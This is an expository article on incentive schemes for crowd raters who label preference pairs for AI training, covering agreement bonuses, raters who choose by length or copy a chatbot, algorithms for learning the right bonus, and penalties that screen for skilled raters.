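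The two differences are equal because shuffling the labels stops the deduction from distinguishing between raters. When the order of the answers is random, every rater picks the first one about half the time, whether she reads them, guesses or chooses by length. The requester therefore deducts about half a point from everyone, which leaves plain output agreement minus a constant.

### Recording choices as longer or shorter

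The requester can keep shuffling the answers on the screen and still make the deduction work by counting each choice as "longer" or "shorter", instead of "first" or "second", when she calculates the scores. Raters who always choose the longer answer then have a frequency of 1 for "longer", and their score falls to zero. Careful raters keep their 0.18 if the longer answer is better half the time. The table gives the match rate and expected score when both raters follow the same strategy, each sees her own random order, and longer answers are no better than shorter ones.

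| Strategy of both raters | Match rate | Score with shuffled labels | Score with "longer" and "shorter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 68% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Click at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always click left | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always choose the answer with more bullet points | 100% | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The new labels also help against a rater who uses only the length rule. If the longer answer is better in 70 per cent of pairs, she scores zero against a careful co-worker, and reading the answers raises her score to 0.15. The smallest sufficient payment falls from 500 cents to 198.

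They even restore the incentive to report honestly in the earlier example, where the longer answer is better in nine pairs out of ten. When Ana finds the shorter answer better, Ben agrees with her only 38 per cent of the time, but that is more than the 26 per cent of pairs on which careful raters choose the shorter answer overall. Reporting "shorter" therefore earns Ana 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 points on average, and reporting "longer" loses her the same amount. The overall frequency matters because her report counts towards the deduction on her other pairs. The requester has to pay more per point, about 463 cents, because careful raters score only 0.065 points on such lopsided pairs.

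The last row of the table shows the method's limits. It assumes that the answer with more bullet points is also the longer one in 80 per cent of pairs. Raters who follow the bullet points then choose the longer answer 80 per cent of the time, so the deduction is 0.68 and they are left with 0.32. Careful raters outscore them only if the answer with more bullet points is the longer one in more than 90 per cent of pairs. The requester can split the pairs by both features and calculate each rater's frequencies within every group, but each frequency is then based on fewer choices, and she can only do this for features she has thought of.

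### Raters who ask the same language model

A rater can also paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot and click on whichever answer it recommends. If Ana and Ben use the same model, and it recommends the same answer each time, they match on every pair without communicating. The model's choices follow no single visible feature, so recording them by length doesn't help much. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that existing detectors of language-model use often need rich data such as text, which a multiple-choice task doesn't supply. They also say that crowd workers are increasingly using language models.

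The copied labels may be accurate. Suppose the model picks the better answer 80 per cent of the time, as often as a careful rater. Ana then matches a careful Ben on 68 per cent of pairs whether she copies or reads, so plain output agreement gives her no reason to read. The requester loses accuracy when she combines copied labels. The majority of three independent careful raters is right 90 per cent of the time, but three copies of one recommendation are right only 80 per cent. She could have got that recommendation directly from the model, probably for much less money. A reward model trained on the copies would also reproduce the language model's preferences, while the requester believed she had bought human ones.

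Zhang and colleagues measure how correlated workers' answers are after accounting for labels that the requester gets from a language model. The idea resembles splitting pairs by length. The Dasgupta–Ghosh score can illustrate it, although Zhang and colleagues' own score may give different numbers. The requester asks the model about every pair and groups the pairs by the answer it recommends. In the group where it recommends the first answer, workers who copy the model always choose that answer, so their frequencies are 1 and they score zero.

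Careful raters still score above zero, because they sometimes agree with each other against the model. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the raters' mistakes, the raters choose the first answer on 68 per cent of the pairs in the first group. The deduction is 0.68² + 0.32² = 0.565, and the score is 0.115. A payment of 260 cents per point would be enough to make reading worthwhile.

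A better model makes the method more expensive. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, careful raters agree on little that it doesn't already predict. Their score falls to 0.034, and the payment per point has to rise to 877 cents. The requester also has to guess which model the raters are using. If her model and theirs recommend the same answer on only 90 per cent of pairs, the copiers score 0.18, which is more than the careful raters score. Careful raters earn as much as copiers only once the two models agree on about 94 per cent of pairs.

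Zhang and colleagues prove that their score works under certain conditions, in a model of crowdsourcing in which workers may collude through a language model. They also report that it robustly detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourcing datasets. Preference pairs are probably harder than tasks with one correct label, since careful raters and raters who copy can both have good reasons to disagree with the majority.

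### What people do when agreement pays

There is little evidence on whether raters use such strategies. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of paying for reports that nobody can check, and finds the evidence on their effects limited and generally weak. Most of the experiments test methods related to output agreement. Some measure whether people coordinate, while others measure whether they make more effort or give more accurate answers.

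The clearest evidence of coordination comes from *Trick or Treat* (2014), an experiment by Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams. They recruited players on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play a peer-prediction game over many rounds. In each round, a player received one of two private signals and could report either one. Her pay depended on her report and another player's, and she could see what each of the four possible outcomes would pay. According to Lehmann, players quickly began to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid better than honesty, and a control group on fixed pay reported more truthfully.

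As Lehmann notes, the game made collusion very easy, with few outcomes, visible payoffs and many rounds in which to learn. It also required no effort, because each player already had the signal, and players on fixed pay had nothing to gain by lying. The experiment is therefore no evidence that fixed pay would make raters read. It does suggest paying the bonuses in one sum at the end of a large batch, because raters who are told after each pair whether they matched can learn much more about what their co-workers are doing.

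Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested effort directly. Participants had to say which of two boxes of blue and yellow marbles was the "true" one, which the researchers had chosen in advance. They knew something about the boxes' contents and could learn more by drawing a marble from the true box, but each draw required an extra, unpaid task. One group received fixed pay, another bet on the correct answer, and a third used peer betting, which meant betting on how common an answer would be among the others. The researchers explained the rewards in full without hinting that honesty was the best strategy.

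The group that bet on the correct answer did the most extra tasks. The peer-betting group did fewer, but still significantly more than the group on fixed pay. Participants who gathered more information also predicted more accurately. This is the most relevant result in Lehmann's review for a requester of preference data, because it shows people doing unpaid work to improve their chance of matching others. But the task had a correct answer, and drawing a marble was the obvious way to find it. Participants also had no superficial cue to coordinate on, whereas preference raters could agree by choosing the longer answer.

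A related scheme improved accuracy in a larger experiment. Karger and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,284 people through the online platform Prolific and randomly assigned them to one of three pay schemes for ten forecasting tasks. One group received fixed pay, and another was paid for accuracy once the outcomes were known. The researchers told the third group that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The third group was significantly more accurate than the group on fixed pay. It was about as accurate as the group paid for accuracy, spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

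Lehmann cautions that the participants may have expected the superforecasters to be close to the truth, which would make honest research the best way to match them. The participants also could not collude with the superforecasters, who played much the same role as trusted raters in Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism, except that every participant was compared with them every time. A requester who had such a team for all her preference pairs would hardly need the other raters.

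In two field tests, researchers paid people using the Peer Truth Serum, a variant of peer prediction that compares answers across several questions. Radanovic and colleagues (2016) used it for peer grading in a real class, and Timko and colleagues (2023) used it for online workers' answers to questions about themselves. Both teams found slight but significant improvements in data quality. They explained only the scheme's basic features to participants, and despite the researchers' checks, it isn't clear that participants understood how it worked.

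Other studies tested the effect of telling people that honesty pays. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) asked laypeople to judge the quality of content under several incentive schemes. Participants who were simply told that truthful answers would maximise their reward were more accurate than those paid under a proper scoring rule, a formula that rewards answers that are close to the known truth. Lehmann describes the difference as highly significant. Frank and colleagues (2017) asked participants to report coin flips and dice rolls, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. Telling them about an algorithm for detecting honesty reduced exaggeration, and showing them their scores after each report added little.

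These results concern what people believe about their pay, so they can't show that agreement pay works. The message may also be untrue, because a requester can't promise that the other raters will work carefully. Lehmann worries that people would stop trusting such instructions if requesters used them too often.

In *Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks*, Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2016) tested how well ordinary workers understand an agreement rule when someone explains it. Their own rule pays more for matching on rare answers than on common ones. If a fraction $f$ of all answers across similar items are the same as the rater's, a match earns her an amount proportional to $1/f$. Always giving the same answer then earns one unit per item, while careful raters in Ana and Ben's situation expect 1.36. The rule shares the weakness of the Dasgupta–Ghosh score. If the requester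 records choices by shuffled labels, two raters who always choose the longer answer each earn two units per item.

In the experiment, 223 Mechanical Turk workers were asked to advise Sam, a fictional student who has to grade an essay A or B. In one version, Sam thinks the essay deserves an A. He expects 20 per cent of all essays to get an A, and he believes there is a 40 per cent chance that his fellow grader Lisa will give this one an A. Matching on an A pays 5 dollars and matching on a B pays 1.25, so an honest A is worth 2 dollars on average and a B only 75 cents. Of the 61 workers who saw the rule in this form, 80.3 per cent gave the right advice. Of the 60 who saw a rival rule by Radanovic and Faltings, which required several steps of addition, 50.0 per cent did.

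To find out how many workers were recommending honesty by default, the researchers also reversed both rules, so that Sam paid penalties where he had earned rewards and did best by lying. Only 52.8 per cent of 53 workers then gave the right advice under Kamble and colleagues' rule, and 59.2 per cent of 49 under the rival rule. Across the normal and reversed versions combined, 67.5 per cent gave the right advice under Kamble and colleagues' rule and 54.1 per cent under the rival rule. The researchers report a p-value of 0.02 for this difference, which corresponds to a one-sided test on the pooled figures. A two-sided test gives about 0.04.

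The workers faced one hypothetical decision, did not have to put effort into judging an essay and had nobody to collude with. But their answers suggest that many people recommend reporting truthfully without working out what it pays. Raters like these might never discover that always choosing the longer answer earns more than reading the answers. They might also not notice that reading earns more than clicking at random, and then the requester would get very little for the bonus.

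## How can a requester find the right bonus without knowing the costs?

The best bonus in the earlier examples depended on the distribution of effort costs, $F$. A requester who starts a new task doesn't know $F$ and can't observe it, because she sees only a rater's clicks. She can try several bonuses and compare the results, but each item on which she tries a bad one wastes money or reduces accuracy. Raters who return for later items also have a reason to spoil the experiment.

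Suppose the requester tries bonuses of 170 and 300 cents on Ana and Ben, and plans to keep the lower one if they agree on about 68 per cent of pairs, as careful readers do. Reading an item takes each of them effort worth 30 cents. At 170 cents, Ana earns 85.6 cents per item after effort if she reads. If she clicks at random, she earns 85 cents, and agreement falls to 50 per cent whatever Ben does. The requester then concludes that 170 cents is too little and keeps the 300-cent bonus, at which Ana can read and earn 174 cents per item after effort. Clicking at random therefore loses her 0.6 cents on each trial item but gains her about 88 cents on each later one.

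Liu and Chen designed two methods of experimenting that remove this gain. The first asks raters for their effort costs, and the second uses only their answers. Both aim to keep regret low, where regret is the difference between what the requester would have got from the best bonus and what she gets from the bonuses she offers, added up over all $T$ items. In the earlier example where a correct label is worth 50 units, the best bonus leaves her with 32.9 units per item and the full-effort bonus with 31.2, so every item at the full-effort bonus adds 1.7 units of regret. Some regret is unavoidable while she experiments, but if the total grows more slowly than the number of items, the average regret per item shrinks towards zero.

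### Asking raters for their costs

In *Learning to Incentivize*, the requester knows the accuracies $P_H$ and $P_L$ and the highest cost $c_{\max}$, but not $F$. She handles each item in four steps:

1. Each rater reports what it would cost her to read the item carefully. If a rater reports nothing, the requester records $c_{\max}$.
2. The requester draws a cut-off at random, with all values between zero and $c_{\max}$ equally likely. Only raters who reported a cost at or below it can earn a bonus for agreement.
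3. For each rater, the requester estimates $F$ from the costs that the *other* raters have reported so far. The threshold equation then gives the bonus at which raters with costs up to the cut-off will read. She adds a small margin, which shrinks as reports accumulate.
4. Raters above the cut-off enter a lottery for the bonus that ignores their answers.

The lottery works like the peer rule, but with simulated coins in place of answers. The requester tosses one coin per rater. It comes up "right" with probability $P_H$ for raters at or below the cut-off and $P_L$ for the rest. An excluded rater wins if her coin matches that of a randomly chosen co-worker. With $P_H$ = 0.8, $P_L$ = 0.55 and two of four raters below the cut-off, her chance is 52 per cent, the same as for an unread answer under the peer rule. She has no reason to read, because her answer doesn't affect her pay.

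Because the cut-off is random, a rater who exaggerates her cost loses money on average. Suppose the highest cost is 90 cents and Ana reports 50 cents when her true cost is 30. If the cut-off lands below 30 or above 50, her pay on this item is the same as if she had told the truth. In 22 per cent of cases it lands in between, and she misses a bonus that would have exceeded her cost by 10 cents on average, so her expected loss is 2.2 cents. In general, a rater who exaggerates her cost by $\sigma$ has an expected loss of $\sigma^2/(2c_{\max})$.

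She gains very little in return. Her report can't raise her own bonus, which depends only on other people's reports. It can raise her co-workers' bonuses, and if they read more as a result, she will match them more often. But her report is one of many, so its effect on their bonuses shrinks as the data grow. The margin also already gives co-workers below the cut-off enough reason to read, and those above it earn nothing extra by reading. A higher bonus changes their effort only if the estimate of $F$ is far off, and Liu and Chen put the probability of that at no more than about $1/t^2$ on item $t$.

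A rater who under-reports her cost is let in more often, and the margin makes this slightly profitable when her true cost is just above the cut-off. If she understates her cost by much more, she will be let in when reading costs her more than the bonus repays. Liu and Chen's proof treats this loss as a deterrent. However, she can avoid it by clicking without reading, which earns her as much on average as the lottery.

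A rater therefore gains almost nothing from a large understatement, but she loses nothing either. As Liu and Chen claim, near-honest reporting is still an approximate equilibrium, in which no rater can gain more than a vanishing amount per item by deviating. But if raters got into the habit of reporting zero, the payments would give them no reason to stop. If everyone reported zero in the square-root example, a requester aiming for an effort threshold of 0.43 would calculate a bonus of 2.84 instead of 4 (leaving out the margin), and raters would read 50 per cent of items instead of 65 per cent.

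The requester learns about costs from these four steps, but the random cut-offs add regret. In the full method, she therefore uses the steps on item $t$ only with probability $\log T/t^{1/3}$, or always if that exceeds 1. On the other items she offers the bonus that looks best so far, under the majority rule. More experiments add more regret but make the bonus more accurate on the remaining items. If she experiments on about $T^z \log T$ items, errors in the bonus add regret of order $T^{1-z/2}$. The regret from experiments and the regret from errors balance at $z = 2/3$, so total regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}\log T$. Ignoring the logarithm, she needs eight times as many items to halve the average regret per item.

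The bound is not very informative for small batches. The schedule has the requester experiment on about 870 of 1,000 items, or about 206,000 of a million. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) describes a similar loss from keeping reports honest in auctions. If a buyer spends $M$ rounds learning what to pay by making decisions that ignore the bids, these rounds can add regret of at least $M/4$. The ability to check answers may not improve the rate by itself. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) bounds regret at order $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\log T$ when a buyer consults one of $N$ forward-looking experts in each round, even though the true outcome becomes known every time.

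### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Raters may find it hard to put a price on reading each pair, and Liu and Chen call cost reports "arguably undesirable for practical applications". Their second method, in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, needs only the labels. The bonus is the amount the requester pays per point of the Dasgupta–Ghosh score, which deducts the agreement that habit alone would produce.

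To choose a bonus, she has to know how accurate raters are when she offers it. She can't check their answers, but she can see how often two of them agree. If each is right with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree with probability

$$p_m = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This is the same as $2p_m - 1 = (2p-1)^2$, so

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{2p_m - 1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 0.68 gives $\sqrt{0.36}$ = 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8. The formula assumes that raters are right at least half the time, because raters who are right only 20 per cent of the time also agree on 68 per cent of items. The version in the paper's algorithm box, which has $\sqrt{2p_m - 1/2}$ as the last term, is wrong because it would turn 0.68 into 1.43, which can't be a probability.

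The estimate becomes unstable as agreement approaches one half. A small error in $p_m$ changes the estimated accuracy by $1/(2(2p-1))$ times as much, and this factor grows without limit as $p$ falls to 0.5. The last column of the table shows how many times two raters must judge the same item to bring the estimate's standard error (typical sampling error) down to 2 percentage points.

| True accuracy | Agreement rate | Change in estimated accuracy per point of error in agreement | Comparisons needed |
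|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 0.8 points | 380 |
| 70% | 58% | 1.25 points | 950 |
| 60% | 52% | 2.5 points | 3,900 |
| 55% | 50.5% | 5 points | 15,600 |

With 400 comparisons and a true accuracy of 60 per cent, the agreement rate is typically off by 2.5 points. If the requester observes 54.5 per cent, she infers an accuracy of 65 per cent. If she observes 49.5 per cent, the formula has a negative number under the square root. In that case, Liu and Chen set the agreement rate to one half and the accuracy to $P_L$, or to a known lower bound on it that exceeds one half. The estimates are worst at low bonuses, where raters read least. A requester who picks the best-looking of many bonuses is also likely to have overestimated the raters' accuracy at that bonus.

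The regret proof understates this problem. It bounds the error factor by $1/(2\sqrt{2P_L-1})$, assuming that the agreement rate never falls below $P_L$. But raters who are right 60 per cent of the time agree on only 52 per cent of items. The correct bound is $1/(2(2P_L-1))$, which for $P_L$ = 0.55 is 5 instead of 1.6. The correction raises the constant in the regret bound but doesn't change how regret grows with $T$.

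### Setting one half's bonus from the other half's answers

The method treats choosing a bonus as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the requester learns how well each option pays off by trying it. She divides the range of possible bonuses into about $T^{1/4}$ equal steps and randomly splits the crowd in half. In each trial round, she picks a bonus that she hasn't tried often enough and offers it to two raters from each half. Each pair judges one item in common, plus some separate items for the deduction, and she records whether their answers to the common item match. Once she has tried every bonus often enough, she offers each half the bonus that looks best in the *other* half's data.

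This split removes Ana's reason to click at random during the trials, because her answers affect only the other half's bonus. Her own bonus, and the bonuses of the co-workers she is scored against, depend on raters she is never compared with. If she clicked at random, she would lose 0.6 cents per trial item and raise only the other half's pay.

Raters could still all agree not to read until the bonus is, say, a dollar higher than necessary. Liu and Chen show that this is not an equilibrium if answers given without reading are better than chance, because a rater then gains by reading an item that is easy enough. The gain may be small, however. With $P_L$ = 0.55 and a bonus of 360 cents, reading earns her only 9 cents more when nobody else reads, so at first she would read only items that cost her less than that.

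Regret is at most of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. It comes from the trial rounds, errors in the estimated accuracies and the gaps between bonus levels, and the schedule makes the regret from each grow at about the same rate. Halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with eight times as many items for the method that uses cost reports. But in that method, the requester already knows $P_H$ and $P_L$.

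The number of trials is again large. In a job of 10,000 rounds, the requester would try each of 10 bonuses about 920 times, leaving fewer than 800 rounds to use what she has learned. In a job of a million rounds, trials take up about 44 per cent of the rounds. This schedule is designed to make the proof work for very large $T$. With a few thousand items, trying four or five bonuses and then stopping would be more sensible.

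### Costs that cluster, raters who improve

Both proofs assume that a small change in the bonus has only a small effect on the requester's payoff. This is reasonable when effort costs are spread out and low costs are the most common. The assumption fails in the earlier example, where every item costs between 0.4 and 0.5 units. If nobody is reading, a requester who raises the bonus step by step sees no change until it reaches 16, when everyone starts. If everyone is already reading, she can lower it to 3.33 before anyone has a reason to stop. Between 3.33 and 16, the accuracy she observes depends on whether raters were already reading, so she can't estimate a single accuracy for each bonus.

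*Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (2026) studies such jumps for a buyer who pays according to an observed outcome but can't see effort. A slightly different payment can lead the agent to choose another action, so a payment close to the best one may give a much worse result, and testing an ordinary grid of payments is not enough. The paper shows that the buyer can still learn, with regret of order $T^{m/(m+1)}$ for $m$ possible outcomes, up to logarithmic factors, or $T^{2/3}$ for two outcomes. The result concerns a single agent, so it doesn't cover raters whose reward for reading depends on whether their co-workers read.

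Raters also change with practice. *From Novice to Expert* (2026) models workers whose performance improves and then levels off, and criticises older models for describing each worker by one fixed number. If a requester tried low bonuses in the first week and high ones in the second, she would mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the bonus. Liu and Chen's posted-price method partly avoids this because it picks at random among the bonuses that need more trials and returns to all of them as the job goes on.

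### Lasting differences between raters and items

In Liu and Chen's models, each rater has a new effort cost for every item, so no rater is consistently fast or slow, though some real raters surely are.

When costs differ persistently between raters, the cost-report method has less information to work with than it appears to. If ten raters each report on 1,000 items but each rater's cost hardly varies, the 10,000 reports contain little more than ten independent observations. Leaving out a rater's own reports when setting their bonus also introduces a lasting bias. The fastest rater's bonus depends on the costs of nine slower people, so it stays too high however long the job runs.

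The posted-price method uses data from each half of the crowd to set the other half's bonus, so it can set the wrong bonuses if the halves of a small crowd differ. Suppose the requester wants every item read, and costs run up to 60 cents in one half and 90 cents in the other, with the same square-root shape. The lower-cost half needs a bonus of 4 dollars and the higher-cost half needs 6. The method instead offers 6 dollars to the lower-cost half and 4 to the higher-cost half, whose raters then read only 71 per cent of items. Random splitting makes such imbalances small in a large crowd, but the method allows crowds as small as four.

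A requester who knows that Ana is fast would like to give her more items or a lower bonus. But then Ana's behaviour would affect her own pay, which both methods are designed to prevent. *From Novice to Expert* instead tries to find the best workers for the money. Giving the whole budget to one worker is close to optimal in that model, but an agreement bonus needs at least two raters on each item.

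Differences in accuracy are easier to handle. In an extension of the posted-price method, Liu and Chen let each rater have her own accuracy $p_i$ at a given bonus and drop the assumption that raters play an equilibrium. If her co-workers are right with average probability $\bar p$ and she matches them with probability $m_i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{m_i + \bar p - 1}{2\bar p - 1}.$$

A rater who agrees on 62 per cent of items with co-workers who are 80 per cent accurate is therefore right 70 per cent of the time. The formula assumes a crowd so large that leaving out one rater doesn't change its average. If a half has only two raters, one 95 per cent accurate and the other 65 per cent, they agree on 63.5 per cent of items, and the original formula gives an average accuracy of 76 per cent instead of the true 80.

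Differences in difficulty between items bias the estimate of accuracy upwards. Suppose raters are always right on half of the items and right 60 per cent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 80 per cent, but they agree on 76 per cent of items, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 86 per cent. Shared habits are a worse problem, because raters who always choose the longer answer agree every time and the formula estimates their accuracy at 100 per cent.

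On preference data, a requester who uses the formula can also mistake honest disagreement for carelessness. If 70 per cent of careful readers prefer the first answer, two of them agree 58 per cent of the time, and the requester infers an accuracy of 70 per cent. She might then raise the bonus to make raters read more, even though they already read everything.

### Reports of skill instead of cost

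Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Online Crowd Learning with Heterogeneous Workers via Majority Voting*, reverse the first method's assumptions. All raters have the same effort cost, but their accuracy after reading varies, and the requester asks them to report it. Raters are tempted to understate their accuracy so that the requester will think they need a larger reward to make reading worthwhile. Huang and colleagues also draw a random cut-off and calculate each rater's reward from the others' reports, but a rater who reports an accuracy below the cut-off gets nothing.

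That last rule seems to encourage exaggeration. A rater who honestly reports a low accuracy is often excluded and earns nothing. If she claims to be perfect, she is always eligible, and she can match the majority more than half the time without reading. Liu and Chen's lottery avoids this problem by paying excluded raters as much as they would expect to earn by answering without reading.

The simulations compare crowds of 100 raters who all follow the same reporting strategy, and average earnings are highest when everyone is honest. They don't test whether one rater could gain by exaggerating while the others stay honest. Huang and colleagues also use "regret" differently, to mean the largest error in the estimated distribution of accuracies. This error can fall to zero while the requester still pays far too much. They leave the case where both costs and accuracies differ to future work.

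### Learning payments from raters' reactions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, object that the posted-price method needs raters to play an equilibrium at every step, which they consider hard to achieve in practice. They treat raters as black boxes and use reinforcement learning to set the payments for each batch of items. The algorithm learns by trial and error which payment sizes bring it the highest total reward over time.

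They also replace the single co-worker with a statistical estimate based on everyone's answers. The algorithm generates many plausible sets of correct labels, and a rater's score on an item is the fraction of these sets that match her answer. She receives a base payment plus $a \times (\text{score} - 0.5)$, where the requester chooses the scale $a$. If the estimate is reliable, a rater with effort cost $c$ gains by reading when $a$ exceeds $c/(P_H - 0.5)$. For Ana, this threshold is 100 cents, compared with 167 under the peer rule. The theorem behind this result requires a large batch and enough accurate raters. By its formula, a batch of 100 items needs five raters who are right 80 per cent of the time, or 13 who are right 60 per cent of the time.

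Accuracy was also difficult to estimate. When Hu and colleagues mixed real labels from a language task with random ones, two popular inference methods overstated the accuracy of the combined labels by as much as 45 percentage points. Their own method had a much smaller bias.

One method keeps the available payment scales far apart to stop a rater from steering the algorithm. A single rater can't cause a move to the next scale if it would cost the requester more than that rater's misleading answers could make it seem worth. Liu and Chen's posted-price method uses finer steps as the job grows, so it has to rely on the split crowd to prevent such steering.

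Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on three kinds of simulated raters, giving it four payment scales to choose from. The table shows the requester's total payoff over 28 batches. The last column comes from an exhaustive search over payment schedules that change every four batches, which no real requester could carry out.

| Simulated raters | Best fixed scale | Learned policy | Best schedule found |
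|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the best-paying strategy | 27.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Choose better-paying strategies more often | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Learn gradually what pays | 11.7 | 15.7 | 17.5 |

Adjusting the payments helped only with raters who learned gradually. With them, the learned policy earned 34 per cent more than the best fixed scale. Real raters may well learn this way, since they have to find out for themselves whether reading is worth the effort. But the policy in the table took 500 practice runs of 28 batches with 100 items each, or 1.4 million items. The algorithm usually settled on a good policy within 100 runs, but that is still 280,000 items. Each run presumably also started with fresh raters, whereas a real requester can't make her raters forget what they have learned.

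A requester with a rough idea of the costs can use simulation to estimate the bonus. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* treats the cost of effort as known and simulates 50 raters who each judge 50 of 500 items. It uses 10,000 samples to estimate how much a rater's score falls when she makes slightly less effort, then sets the payments so that the money she loses equals the cost of the effort she saves. For preference pairs, the requester could get a first estimate of the costs by timing a few people she trusts, then use live trials only to check the simulated bonus.

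## What changes when raters differ in skill and disagreement is penalised?

A higher bonus can persuade a rater to read carefully, but it can't make her a good judge. One rater might find the error in a mortgage calculation nine times in ten, while another reads every line and still misses it half the time. The requester would like the second to leave the work to the first but can't tell them apart. Liu and Chen assume that raters differ in effort cost and are equally accurate. Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues (2013), in *Dwelling on the Negative*, instead assume that raters all have the same known effort cost $C$ and differ in accuracy.

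Each rater judges which of two items ranks higher, and there is a correct answer. If she makes the effort, she finds it with probability $q$, her accuracy, which she knows. If she makes no effort, she can only guess at random. The requester pays her $a$ if she agrees with a co-worker and $d$ if she disagrees, where $d$ can be negative. She can also pass, which earns nothing and takes no effort.

### Why poor judges don't pass

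A rater who tosses a coin agrees with her co-worker half the time, however good the co-worker is, so her expected pay is $(a + d)/2$ per item. Passing earns zero. Guessing therefore pays better than passing whenever $a + d$ is positive, and the requester can only prevent it with a penalty at least as large as the reward. Under a plain agreement bonus, even a rater who knows she cannot do the task should expect to earn more by guessing on every item than by passing.

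### Admitting only accurate raters

Suppose that accuracies are spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, and the requester wants only raters who are right at least 80 per cent of the time. These raters make up 40 per cent of the crowd, and their average accuracy is 90 per cent. The weakest of them agrees with a random admitted co-worker with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if she reads and 0.5 if she guesses. Reading is worth her effort if

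$$(0.74 - 0.5)(a - d) \ge C,$$

so agreement has to pay at least 4.17$C$ more than disagreement.

Without negative payments, the cheapest solution is to pay 4.17$C$ for agreement and nothing for disagreement. The average admitted rater agrees 82 per cent of the time and so earns 3.4$C$ on average. But the requester also needs a way to tell whether a rater is above the threshold, so that it can keep the others out. Witkowski and colleagues call this a quality oracle, and a perfectly reliable entrance test would serve as one.

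If everyone can join, every rater ends up guessing. The 60 per cent of raters below the threshold guess, which lowers the average accuracy of co-workers to 66 per cent. Reading then raises even a perfectly accurate rater's chance of agreement by only 16 percentage points, which is worth 0.67$C$, so she guesses too. With this spread of accuracies, no bonus below about 10.4$C$ would get anyone to read.

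A penalty can replace the entrance test. The requester keeps the difference of 4.17$C$ and lowers both payments until the weakest rater she wants just covers her effort:

$$0.74a + 0.26d = C.$$

The solution is $a$ = 2.08$C$ and $d$ = −2.08$C$. The average admitted rater receives 0.82 × 2.08$C$ − 0.18 × 2.08$C$ = 1.3$C$. If the effort cost is 30 cents, as for Ana and Ben, each rater gains or loses 62.5 cents per item. The average pay is 40 cents per item, compared with 1.02 dollars without penalties.

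A rater who is right 70 per cent of the time would agree with her co-workers on 66 per cent of items. Her expected pay would be 0.67$C$, less than her effort cost, so reading isn't worth her effort. Guessing earns her zero on average, the same as passing. The requester can make guessing lose money on average by raising the reward to 2.14$C$ and the penalty to 2.26$C$. The threshold stays at 80 per cent, and average pay rises only to 1.35$C$.

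The same calculation works for other thresholds.

| Minimum accuracy | Share of raters admitted | Reward and penalty | Average pay with penalties | Average pay without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 8.33$C$ | 3.0$C$ | 11.3$C$ |
| 70% | 60% | 3.57$C$ | 1.8$C$ | 5.3$C$ |
| 80% | 40% | 2.08$C$ | 1.3$C$ | 3.4$C$ |
| 90% | 20% | 1.39$C$ | 1.1$C$ | 2.5$C$ |

Even with the free quality oracle assumed in the last column, labels cost more than twice as much as they do with penalties. Witkowski and colleagues put the increase at a factor of 2 to 5, depending on the threshold. Labels from better raters are also cheaper, because the weakest admitted rater gains more by reading the item. However, at a threshold of 90 per cent, a requester has to offer each item to five raters, on average, to get one label.

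Witkowski and colleagues expect the same principle to sort raters by effort cost. If the reward and the penalty are both $a$ and co-workers have an average accuracy of $\bar q$, a rater with effort cost $c$ should take part if

$$a(2q - 1)(2\bar q - 1) \ge c.$$

Among equally accurate raters, those with low costs join and the others decline. If both accuracy and cost vary, whether a rater joins depends on both. With 62.5 cents at stake and co-workers who are right 90 per cent of the time, a rater with 70 per cent accuracy joins if reading costs her less than 20 cents, while one with 85 per cent accuracy declines if it costs her 40. The requester can then no longer guarantee a minimum accuracy of 80 per cent.

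### Collecting the penalty

If the requester adds a base payment of 2.08$C$ so that nobody loses money on an item, the payments go back to 4.17$C$ and zero, and guessing becomes profitable again. Giving the base payment to raters who pass on the item as well avoids this problem, but it is expensive. With a threshold of 80 per cent, 2.5 raters would receive it for every label, which brings the total to 6.5$C$ per label.

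Adding up gains and losses over a batch is more practical. On 100 items, a rater with 80 per cent accuracy expects 30 dollars, with a standard deviation of about 5.50 dollars, so she will almost certainly end with a positive balance. A rater who guesses ends in debt nearly half the time. If the requester forgives a guesser's debts but pays out her winnings, guessing earns about 2.49 dollars per batch. At ten seconds a click, that is 9 dollars an hour, the value Ana puts on her time. A deposit of 12.50 dollars would cover the guesser's losses in 98 per cent of batches, but good raters, too, may refuse to send money to a requester they don't know.

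Raters who dislike losses will decline to join more often than the model predicts. Suppose a rater gives each cent of pay below her effort cost one and a half times the weight of a cent above it. If she judges each item separately, she will join only if her accuracy is at least about 89 per cent. If she judges the batch as a whole, the effect nearly disappears, which is another reason to pay raters at the end of the batch.

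Better-paid work elsewhere has a similar effect. If raters could earn 15 dollars an hour instead of 9, two minutes of reading would cost them 50 cents. At the old payments of 62.5 cents, the threshold would rise from 80 to 93 per cent accuracy, and only 14 per cent of raters would join. The penalty should attract the most accurate raters, but it may drive them away if they also have the best alternatives.

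The scheme also requires raters to know how accurate they are. A rater who is right 60 per cent of the time but believes she is right 80 per cent would read carefully and lose 20 cents per item, counting her effort. She might quit after seeing her results, but the requester would already have her labels.
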